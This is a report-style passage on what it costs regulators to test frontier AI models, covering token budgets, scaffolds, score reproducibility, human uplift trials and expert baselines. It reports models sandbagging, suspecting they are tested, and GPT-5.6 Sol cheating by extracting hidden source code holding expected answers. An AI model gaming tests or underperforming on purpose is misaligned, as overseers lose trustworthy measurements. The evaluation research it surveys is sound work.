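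Attempts also often end before they reach the token limit. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Without feedback, this rule ended at least 92% of attempts on every benchmark except Terminal-Bench, where about a third used up all their tokens. When most attempts end early, raising the limit adds much less to the cost than the formula suggests. A regulator can't count on this, though, because nearly every attempt on the Erdős problems used its full allowance.

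### Cost per success as a stopping rule

If the score keeps rising, the tester needs another reason to stop. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes expected cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In one of its tasks, a model had to exploit a misused encryption scheme and succeeded in 1.7% of attempts. At $3.81 per attempt, that is $224 per success. On a harder task, moving through a network, the model succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. A criminal who can retry freely could afford either, even though both success rates sound low.

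The cost per success also varies with the token limit. It is high at a very low limit because the model rarely succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly go into attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI found this pattern on its harder tasks and suggests that testers use the low point to choose a budget.

The dip in tokens per success probably comes too early, though, to show what a model can do. Suppose that AISI's example model follows the logarithmic rule exactly and that every attempt uses its full budget. With a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, a success takes 40 million tokens on average. That average is lowest, at about 37 million, with a budget of about 2.9 million, where the model succeeds about 8% of the time. With a budget of 50 million, the success rate is 30%, but each success takes about 167 million tokens. A tester who stopped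 at the dip would report a success rate of about 8% for a model that can reach 30%. The dip shows the budget at which an attacker would use the fewest tokens per success. For tasks that no attempt solves with fewer than 10 million tokens, the tester can't calculate tokens per success until an attempt has used at least that many.

Irregular's other suggestion, to tie the cutoff to what a plausible attacker could spend, seems more useful to a regulator. The regulator then doesn't have to show that a model can't do something at any price. It also has to publish the amount, since failing a task after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence of a model's limits than failing after $2. Testing this way can still be expensive. If the cutoff were $10,000 per task and the model failed 20 of the 71 cyber tasks, those failures alone would cost $200,000.

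The right cutoff is hard to choose and goes out of date. Irregular recommends adding a margin because a challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, and attackers may have better tools than the testers. The measure also suits some attackers better than others. A criminal group trying thousands of targets cares about the average cost of a break-in. A state-backed group attacking one well-defended system may get only a few tries before the defenders notice, so it cares more about the chance that each try succeeds.

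### Elicitation beyond tokens

McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used one plain scaffold, and they describe their scores as a lower bound on what the models can do. A better scaffold can raise scores a lot. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The better scaffold had prompts written for the benchmark, including separate steps for isolating the bug and writing tests. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that differences in elicitation changed the result on some agentic tasks much more than differences between model versions did. These findings are about old models, and newer ones may depend less on their scaffolds.

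Figures for the labour of tuning scaffolds are rare. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) mentions that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks on it for two of the models in its time-horizon study. A regulator would probably have to pay for some of this work again with each new model.

More effort can also lower scores if the testing software is poor. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five low-cost models 100 programming tasks each. In one setup, with a budget up to four times as large, the model wrote three solutions and then chose one. Scores were 8.6 points lower on average than with a single ordinary attempt. Much of the loss occurred because the software counted a run as a failure when the model returned no usable choice, though a tester who hadn't read the transcripts would have blamed the model. When the team replayed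 the saved solutions and kept the first available one in such cases, the loss became a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost.

Refusals can affect scores more than anything else on this list. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Kassianik and colleagues' hacking challenges rose by 78 points after OpenAI verified the team's account, while the largest gain from extra money in the same paper was 18.8 points. Verification may not explain all of the rise, because other scores also changed over the same weeks. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 79.5% to 72.6% on the challenges, and Sol fell from 91.4% to 78.8% on defensive work, in which the model investigates an incident using security logs. But these changes of 7 to 13 points are far too small to explain a 78-point rise.

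A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes the main proposed remedy, fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the best possible behaviour on very similar tasks. A model that was holding back should then improve sharply. None of the experiments above fine-tuned a model, so they don't show how much fine-tuning would raise scores. Fine-tuning also requires more access than an ordinary customer has, and someone has to produce the examples. The EU's implementing regulation lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, which would make fine-tuning possible.

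Models that suspect they are being tested, as Mythos 5.2 sometimes did, are harder to deal with because neither a bigger budget nor a better scaffold removes the suspicion. A regulator could write tasks that look more like real work, but the environments would cost more to build.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's researchers aim to put about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, using a model whose safeguards don't hold back its abilities. Always exceeding the attacker's effort would be more cautious, but they reject it as probably too much work for the added safety. They call the right amount of effort an open question. With too little, someone may find a better technique after the model is already in wide use.

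### Is the developer's budget enough?

One objection to spending this much is that a regulator only has to match the developer's budget, because a reproduction checks whether the reported result is true and a different budget tests a different claim. Fixed limits are also useful for tracking progress over time. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens for this purpose, partly because recent models succeed so often without it that their time horizons can't be calculated. For some tests, a larger budget would be a waste. HealthBench scores barely changed, and doubling the spending cap on Kassianik and colleagues' defensive tasks raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score only from 73.0% to 73.9%.

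Developers often don't disclose their testing budgets, however. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for their seven benchmarks, including developers' announcements and system cards, research papers and leaderboards. Of these, 42 gave no token limit and 34 didn't say how many attempts the model had at each task. A regulator with legal powers can ask for these details, which are among the cheapest things it could request.

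A regulator that promises to match the developer's budget lets the developer decide how thoroughly both of them test, and that budget may be too small. Usual budgets understated scores by about 12 points on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and a 10-million-token limit would have missed 8% of AISI's cyber tasks entirely. The developer also has a reason to test less thoroughly, since a low score on a dangerous-capability test makes a model easier to release.

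To guard against this without raising every limit, the regulator can use the developer's transcripts and token counts to plot success against tokens for each test. This requires no new model runs, and the regulator can then spend its money on the tests where the curve was still rising at the end. AISI is working on a similar idea, which it calls a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model solve additional tasks. It is also trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs. If that works, it would avoid much of the exponential cost, but a forecast from a short curve will miss any task that the model starts to solve only after tens of millions of tokens.

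A flat curve can also mislead, because more attempts may raise a score that longer attempts do not. On HealthBench, where longer attempts added almost nothing, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. The share of tasks with at least one success was 50% with the long attempt and 78% with the ten short ones. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, using ten short attempts added only 3 to 6 points, and the three newest models did worse with them on FrontierMath. A regulator could therefore split its token budget into many short attempts for question-and-answer tests, but would do better to use longer attempts for long tasks with tools, such as cyberattacks.

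## Attempts to reproduce published scores

The token limit is only one of the settings that a second team has to match. The team has to guess any settings the original testers didn't record, and a wrong guess can change a score more than switching models would.

### How one setting can wipe out a score

In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight public cybersecurity benchmarks with a total of 48,662 questions. Most questions are multiple-choice or ask for a short answer in a fixed format, so they are much easier to run than a test in which a model attacks a network. The team still found 15 recurring ways the testing procedure distorted the results.

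The largest distortion from a single run setting came from a stop sequence, a piece of text that ends a model's answer as soon as the model writes it. RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, uses the line break. That works for a model that replies with one letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers. The software cut it off at the first line break, in the middle of the reasoning, found no answer in the empty output and marked the question wrong. Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% on all five parts of the benchmark. When Berriche and colleagues removed the stop sequence, deleted the reasoning and scored the answer that followed, the score rose to 85.9%. In one place they attribute the whole gain to the stop sequence, but in another they also mention raising the output limit, which had been 100 tokens, so both changes may have contributed.

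The other failure was caused by a benchmark called SecEval, which limited output to five tokens. That is enough for a few letters, but the team ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejects any request with a limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The testing software saved Azure's error messages as answers and searched them for the letters A to D. Occasionally a letter in the error text matched the correct answer, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

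Anyone who reads a few transcripts would catch both failures, and a score far below guessing is suspicious. Each failure affected only one of the ten models. A smaller gap is harder to spot. The CyberMetric paper, which covers another of the eight benchmarks, gives a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random a model's word choices are), but the released script leaves the temperature unset. Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 57.2% with the paper's settings and 17.2% with the script's default settings. Either score would look plausible for a small model. The same change shifted the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.2 points, which suggests a regulator testing frontier models would see fewer problems of this kind.

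Berriche and colleagues also compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine settings, including the prompt, the output limit and the scoring rule. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the documentation left 36 unstated and conflicted with the code on another eight. Someone working from the documentation alone would have to guess the 36 and might get the other eight wrong.

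### Checking a reimplemented test

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests that volunteers have rewritten to run on Inspect, AISI's testing software. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the collection's first eight months, when it grew to more than 70 tests. To check a rewritten test, contributors run a frontier model on it and compare the score with the original implementation's. If the scores differ by more than 5%, someone has to find out why. Scores differ this much fairly often because authors don't publish details such as the temperature or the exact service they used to access the model.

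Contributors are supposed to run the whole dataset when they can, but they often run a random subset that costs no more than $100 or covers 10–20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this adds noise and can miss rare but important cases. On 100 questions that a model gets right half the time, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so even an exact reproduction would give a score more than 5 points from the true one about a third of the time.

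The $100 cap is a bigger problem for tests in which a model works over many turns. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt at its cyber tasks, and at that price $100 buys ten attempts. Abbas and colleagues note that agents may fail every task in such a small sample, and matching scores of zero don't show that the copy works. Contributors then have to read the logs to check that the agent isn't failing because of an obvious, fixable fault.

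The labour is harder to price than the compute. Volunteers work in groups of five to ten engineers under one project manager, on a five-week schedule. They spend a week on induction, write a plan that the manager and a colleague review, build the test, and check each other's work in pairs. Five weeks is calendar time for volunteers, so it overstates the hours worked, but it gives a sense of how many steps it takes to produce a copy of a paper's test that can be trusted.

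Contributors also have to repeat the manual checks whenever someone updates a test. Abbas and colleagues call these checks a substantial overhead and hope to automate them. Tests can break even when nobody has changed them. When OpenAI removed one option from its o3 and o4-mini models, several scaffolds that Kapoor and colleagues used stopped working.

### Several institutes testing the same agents

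*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) describes how government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK worked with the European Commission on the same tests. The report lists 70 contributors. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents and treated the scores as secondary.

One half of the exercise covered hacking. The UK's AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They agreed beforehand on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to a command line and Python. All three used CAISI's adapted version of Cybench, and AISI proposed code to translate each model's messages and commands into a common format. Each institute then varied different settings while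 holding the rest constant.

The three institutes divided up the work more than they reproduced each other's results. The results are broken down by model and setting, so they don't show how closely the institutes would agree if they ran an identical test. They do show which differences in setup would have mattered. Rewording the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on success. Higher temperatures made one of the two models perform worse. Doubling the token limit barely improved success, unlike in AISI's later experiments with stronger models.

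Faults in the test environments caused some of the failures. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent's computer couldn't reach a file that opened normally in a web browser, and both models failed all ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider leaving out tasks that repeatedly fail because of these faults. An institute that repaired or dropped the tasks would report a higher score than one that reran them unchanged, and both could defend their choice.

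The other half covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes judged the transcripts in their own languages. The institutes had to agree on much more than in the first half, including what counted as passing. They disagreed, for example, on whether an agent does harm if it sends personal data to a doctor without removing names. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark a case as impossible to assess. The institutes also had to decide which parts of the software to translate, because a tool could fail if a name changed in the task but not in the matching tool.

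The organisers had to rewrite the instructions for the two AI models acting as judges because the original described only ways to fail. The judges still disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. France tried another version of the instructions on a different model, and South Korea varied the temperature and model size.

Two careful teams can score the same transcript of an agent's behavior differently, and more compute won't help a regulator resolve the difference.

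### The leaderboard rerun that didn't happen

Ndzomga, a co-author of the agent leaderboard paper, added up the costs of 242 runs on the leaderboard, which came to $46,000, and analysed the results already there. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* incorrectly describes this as an independent reproduction at almost the same cost as the original $40,000. The two totals are close because they mostly count the same bills, and there is no second set of scores to compare.

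A reasonable guess at the compute cost of a real rerun of that size is $46,000, before staff costs. This figure does not indicate how closely the rerun would match the published scores.

### What a developer has to hand over

The examples above suggest what a regulator should ask for before a rerun.

| What the developer hands over | What its absence costs the regulator |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, including its safeguards and reasoning setting | The whole compute bill, if it turns out to have tested a different model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies swap the model behind an unchanged name without notice. |
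| Prompts | Engineers' time to write and try out replacements. On CyberMetric, four of ten models misread a placeholder in the prompt, and one scored 1.0% where unaffected models typically scored 91.9%. |
| Scaffold and tools | As much as a person-week to set up each benchmark, and perhaps more compute. When Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. |
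| Limits on tokens, time, turns and answers, and any stop sequences | Compute for the highest plausible limit, plus the work of calculating what lower limits would have given. |
| Scoring code, including any grader model and its instructions | Staff time to try several rules on the same answers. On one set of saved answers, Berriche and colleagues got 0.3% for Primus-Merged with one released rule and 80.0% with another. |
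| Random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices | Extra attempts to average out the randomness. |
| Excluded runs, with reasons | The ability to check the average at all. |

Seeds are probably the least valuable item. A model that runs on the developer's servers may give different outputs for the same seed, and in a long task a small early difference can change what the agent does later. The result of every attempt would be more useful, because it would show how much the developer's own scores varied.

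Records of excluded runs are the hardest to replace. On a CTI-Bench task that asks for the type of weakness behind each software vulnerability, the model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. The benchmark's published rule excludes unreadable answers, so the score is 100%. Counting them as wrong gives 0.2%. Berriche and colleagues could calculate both scores because the rule was public and the answers were saved. If a developer discards failed runs without keeping a list, a regulator can't find out which runs the developer averaged by rerunning the test.

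Handing over test records needn't be expensive. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a shared format for them and software that converts logs from Inspect and other common testing tools. Secrecy is a stronger objection than expense. Abbas and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to give outsiders access to a private test without risking a leak into training data. A regulator could work on the developer's premises instead, but would then depend on the developer's equipment.

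### Chance, settings or misreporting

Chance is the simplest explanation when a regulator's score differs from the developer's. In the joint exercise, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and the other model did so in 39. If the regulator pays for enough attempts, repeating the test with the same settings shows how much of the gap could be due to chance.

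If the gap is too large to be due to chance, the regulator should next check the settings, changing one at a time. Changes to the scoring cost almost nothing, because the regulator can apply a different rule to answers it has already saved, and any difference in the score must come from the rule. Changes to prompts, limits or tools need new runs. The list of settings in the handover shortens this search.

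Misreporting means that the developer published a score that its own records don't support, or left out runs that would have changed it. A mismatch between the published and rerun scores isn't enough to show this, since good-faith mistakes can produce gaps as large as cheating would. Qwen3.6 lost 85.9 points because of a benchmark's released settings, which benefited nobody. Honest teams also make mistakes when writing up their results. In Seah and colleagues' analysis, Model E got worse at higher temperatures, but their summary of key findings names Model F instead. A regulator that rechecked the summary would find the contradiction, but would be wrong to conclude that anyone had lied.

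To show misreporting, the regulator needs to compare the published claim with the developer's transcripts, scoring output and list of runs. It makes sense to do this before paying for a rerun.

A rerun may also fail to expose a developer that misreported its score. Suppose a developer runs a 50-task capability test ten times, on a model that succeeds about half the time, and publishes only the lowest score. On average, that score could be as much as 11 points below the model's true rate. A regulator that ran the test once would probably get a higher score, but the standard error of a single run is about 7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. More runs would show that the published score was too low, but the regulator would need the records of the developer's other nine runs to find out why.

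## Trials with human participants and expert baselines

Some evaluations need human participants, and more compute can't replace them. A regulator may want to know whether novices with the model's help get further in a laboratory than novices without it, or whether a score of 40% on a hacking test is better than a professional's. To find out, the regulator has to recruit, pay and supervise people, and the cost identity counts this under *H*.

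### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with sensitive laboratory work. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The team chose safe materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody made anything dangerous.

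The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught them only safety rules and, before the assignment, how to use language models in general.

The preregistered main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this good for the model group about three times in four. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. It also got further through the steps within each task. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models multiply a novice's success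 on a typical task by 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

That interval covers a moderate handicap and a large benefit, mainly because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{8.57\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and 8.57 is the constant for a one-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. The expected rates give 72 people per group, close to what the team recruited. With the 6.6% that the internet group actually achieved, detecting a doubling to 13.2% would take about 350 per group, or 700 people in all.

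### What the trial probably cost

The paper has twelve authors, eight of whom collected data. Two coordinators carried samples to the assessors so the assessors wouldn't know who had used a model. An independent statistician made the random draw, three outsiders judged who had followed the protocol, and an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts authorised publication. The team also had to keep the two groups in separate rooms and block every known AI tool on the internet group's devices. Even so, four people in that group admitted to some AI use.

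The non-profit Sentinel Bio, the Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded the trial. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announces the study without giving a sum, and Hong and colleagues mention hourly pay and a bonus in their methods but no amounts. Later job adverts allow a rough estimate of participants' pay. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, offered $26.25 an hour for a similar eight-week project in summer 2026, plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400. Participants in the 2025 trial attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours in total, or $594,000 at that rate before bonuses.

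Active Site has advertised a research associate post at $65,000 to $80,000 a year. If the eight people who collected data each earned that for half a year, their pay would add $260,000 to $320,000. With laboratory space, equipment, materials and sequencing, the whole trial probably cost more than a million dollars. The participants' wages alone are about 30 times the $20,000 compute bill for AISI's cyber suite, and would rise to about $2.7 million in a 700-person version.

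### Why a regulator can't repeat it for each release

Timing is a bigger obstacle than money. For most of the trial, participants used models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The team added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August, the latter with less than a week left in the trial. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex.

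A regulator could shorten the six months, since Hong and colleagues wrote their analysis code before they learned who was in which group. Shortening the eight weeks would give novices less time to learn. If such a trial had begun when Anthropic published its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic would have released Opus 5.5 before the trial ended and Mythos 5.2 two weeks after it ended.

A repeat also wouldn't be the same experiment. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials. One pointed out that the same participants would perform differently six months later because everyone gets more used to working with language models. Another, who was studying cyberattacks, noticed that a model had started refusing more requests although its name hadn't changed. A regulator with the power to demand a fixed version of the model could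 avoid the second problem but not the first.

### Written trials and tests of the model alone

The cheapest human trials have participants answer questions or write plans at a computer. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* advertises one for an unnamed AI laboratory, in which science graduates with no biology degree work for 16 hours over two days and are paid $640 each. At that rate, two groups of 16 would cost about $20,500. A trial with 110 people, the median size of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed, would cost about $70,000. Expert grading would cost extra, but a regulator could afford such a trial for every major release.

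But a written trial can produce very different results from a laboratory trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also used in the laboratory trial but made no detectable difference there to whether participants completed the sequence.

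The studies don't contradict each other, because accuracy on written questions and success at laboratory tasks are different measures. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't tell when a model's answer is wrong, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups in their study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A regulator that relied on written trials might therefore raise concerns too early. But the laboratory result is weak reassurance, because so few people finished.

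Testing the model alone is cheaper still. The Frontier Model Forum says the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, is available to regulators. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often scored higher than novices using them. A model-only score may therefore overstate what an untrained person can get out of the model today, which suits a cautious regulator. But the score doesn't measure how much of the model's ability a user can draw on, or how that will change as people get better at prompting.

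### Specialists who probe the model

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether the help would work. They can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed test can't do, and they can finish within a week or two. But red-teaming usually has no comparison group, so it doesn't measure how much the model added to what a person could have found without it. The result also depends on a few people's judgement.

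Advertised pay for experts gives a lower bound on the cost. Prolific's *Biology*, a recruitment page for AI training and evaluation work, mentions rates of up to $60 an hour for biologists, who qualify with a test of 10 to 15 minutes. Specialists in biological or chemical weapons who also hold a security clearance are much scarcer and presumably charge more. Hiring ten people for five eight-hour days would cost a regulator $24,000 at $60 an hour, or $80,000 at an assumed $200. Biology, chemistry and cyber each need their own team, which brings the total to between $72,000 and $240,000 per release. Finding thirty such people who are free in the same week and don't work for the developer may be harder than paying them.

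A regulator also can't easily match the developer's effort. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that it is often unclear from published model documentation whether participants in an uplift study had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something in depth.

### One shared trial per generation

Developers and regulators could instead jointly fund one large laboratory trial every year or so. Hong and colleagues' trial already partly followed this approach, using models from three developers and help from staff at six companies. The organisation behind it seems able to run laboratory projects regularly. *Molecular Biology Technician*, from Panoplia Laboratories, the non-profit whose website hosts the trial's registration documents, advertised six weeks of work in early 2026 at $30 an hour. Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate* offers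 up to 16 weeks that autumn at the same rate, with a $2,000 bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials as one way to address low completion rates. On Active Site's terms, a 16-week trial would cost up to $11,600 per participant, or $1.7 million for 150 people.

Such a trial measures the effect of a group of models and can't show which of them helped. The regulator would have to extrapolate to any model released afterwards. It could give the new model and the trial's models the same written tests and treat a large jump in the score as a reason for a new trial. But written scores were a poor guide to laboratory success in the one large trial so far, so a higher score might not mean that the new model is more helpful in the laboratory.

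A shared trial could still collect more information from each participant. Hong and colleagues got a clearer signal by counting how many steps people completed, instead of only whether they finished. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored, and the estimated probability that models helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Partial progress is less alarming than success, but a trial of 150 people is at least large enough to measure it.

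### What expert baselines cost

A baseline needs fewer people than a trial, but they have to be skilled, and the tasks keep getting longer. METR relies on baselines to calculate its time horizons. Its January 2026 suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. In the previous suite, it had measured times for six of the 14 tasks of that length.

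Expert estimates are cheap, but experts do not always predict other people's performance well. Before the biology trial, subject specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, and both figures were far too high. An error in a baseline matters as much as an error in the model's score. If a task that METR estimates at eight hours takes people 16, a model that completes it is more capable than the estimate suggests.

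METR did pay for measurements on its earlier suites. RE-Bench, its 2024 set of AI research problems, included 71 attempts by human experts at tasks of roughly eight hours, or about 570 hours of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's first paper on the method, used over 800 baselines totalling 2,529 hours, including those from RE-Bench. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview, METR's Rein recalled that baselines for the main set of tasks, excluding RE-Bench, cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands.

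Public hourly rates are roughly consistent with that. Prolific's top rate for biologists is $60, *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives $45 to $100 for tutors in competition mathematics, and Ord's comparison used about $120 for a software engineer. At $60 to $120 an hour, METR's 2,529 hours would cost $150,000 to $300,000.

The table gives the cost of a baseline for one 16-hour task with three experts. The second column adds 16 hours of paid preparation for each expert. The third also assumes that half of all attempts fail after the full 16 hours, so the regulator needs six people to get three successes. METR calculates its times from successful attempts only, so it has to pay for failed attempts that it can't include in the average.

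| Hourly rate | Three attempts | With preparation | With preparation, half failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $2,880 | $5,760 | $11,520 |
| $100 | $4,800 | $9,600 | $19,200 |
| $120 | $5,760 | $11,520 | $23,040 |

The preparation figure comes from *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments. Its 24 experts, recruited from organizations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and Oxford, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before seeing the task. At least two experts attempted each task, and the better attempt became the baseline. This baseline is harder to beat than METR's average of successful times, and it gets harder with each extra expert. The same model can therefore beat the human baseline under one rule but not the other.

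Time limits matter as much. Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models beat experts on three of four tests, but the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. With an afternoon per question, the experts might have won. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, would have developers state at least how long people had and what resources they could use. A regulator could start from the developer's baseline records and pay to repeat only a sample, concentrating on the tests where the model scored just below the experts.

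Expert baselines will cost more as models improve. METR estimated in January that the length of task a model can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. At that rate, a baseline at the limit of a model's ability would go from 16 hours to about 110 in a year. The cost of three experts at $120 an hour would rise from $5,760 to about $40,000, and each would need almost three working weeks.

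Creating tasks costs more than running baselines. Rein said it was the most expensive and difficult part of METR's work at the time, so a regulator that wants its own suite should expect tasks and baselines together to cost more than twice as much as the baselines alone. Someone has to write each task or adapt a real one, build its environment and check that a model can't get a high score by exploiting the scoring rule.

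### How long a test stays useful

A regulator can reuse a baseline only while the task stays the same, and tasks need fixing. Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and changed another 53, together 40% of the suite, because some had confusing descriptions, some were scored incorrectly and some were easy to cheat on. It re-estimated how long humans take on 26 of the changed tasks.

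Models outgrew the top end of METR's new suite in 99 days. METR released the suite on 29 January 2026, noting that it already had few tasks the latest models couldn't do. On 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. AISI had the same problem with its cyber suite, where the best models' estimated horizon was longer than the longest task.

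Some tests are already too easy for a comparison with experts when they are released. When the Virology Capabilities Test came out in 2025, the leading model already outscored 94% of expert virologists. The expert baseline still shows that models passed the experts, but it can't help a regulator distinguish between later models.

Leaked questions also make a test unusable sooner, for human participants as well as models. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks posted in full online, and the team stopped collecting data on one of the benchmarks early. Private tasks stay usable longer, but the regulator has to show them to the model it is testing, often on the developer's own servers, which could log them. For openly released models, METR uses only hosting companies that keep no data. In the EU, the Commission's power to make a developer switch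 off logging would also protect the tasks.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended shared libraries of tasks because of the economies of scale. Baselining thirty long tasks at $11,520 each costs about $346,000, which is about $115,000 per model if three models are tested and $35,000 if ten are. A public body that tests every developer's models can test ten models before the tasks become too easy, while a single developer may not. But the tasks could leak from any organisation that holds a copy, so a regulator would probably want to share some of them and keep the rest private.

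## How long outside evaluators have had before launch

Tests without human participants are quicker, but evaluators still have to fit them between the day a developer hands over a model and the day it launches. The launch date is public, but the handover date often isn't. Neither AISI's account of testing Claude Mythos Preview nor METR's account of testing GPT-5.6 Sol includes it, so outsiders have to use other dates to work out how long the evaluators had.

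### What testers got, model by model

Mythos Preview has the best-documented timetable. According to its system card, Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and released it only to selected partners, for defensive security work. Outside testers therefore had at most 42 days, unless some of them got the model before Anthropic's own staff did. This was too short for at least one group, which tested the model on AI research tasks that take a long time to run. Anthropic describes the model as "severely time constrained" in these tests. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning project, and Anthropic attributes its failure to find the fifth partly to the time limit.

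AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers hacking challenges and two simulated networks. The model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control network. Its performance on the networks was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and neither network had active defenders.

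A few weeks later AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI used 95 hacking challenges at four levels of difficulty, and that GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert ones on average. It also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

METR (2026) had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. METR still couldn't measure the model's time horizon, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't endorse any of these figures, and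 it based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

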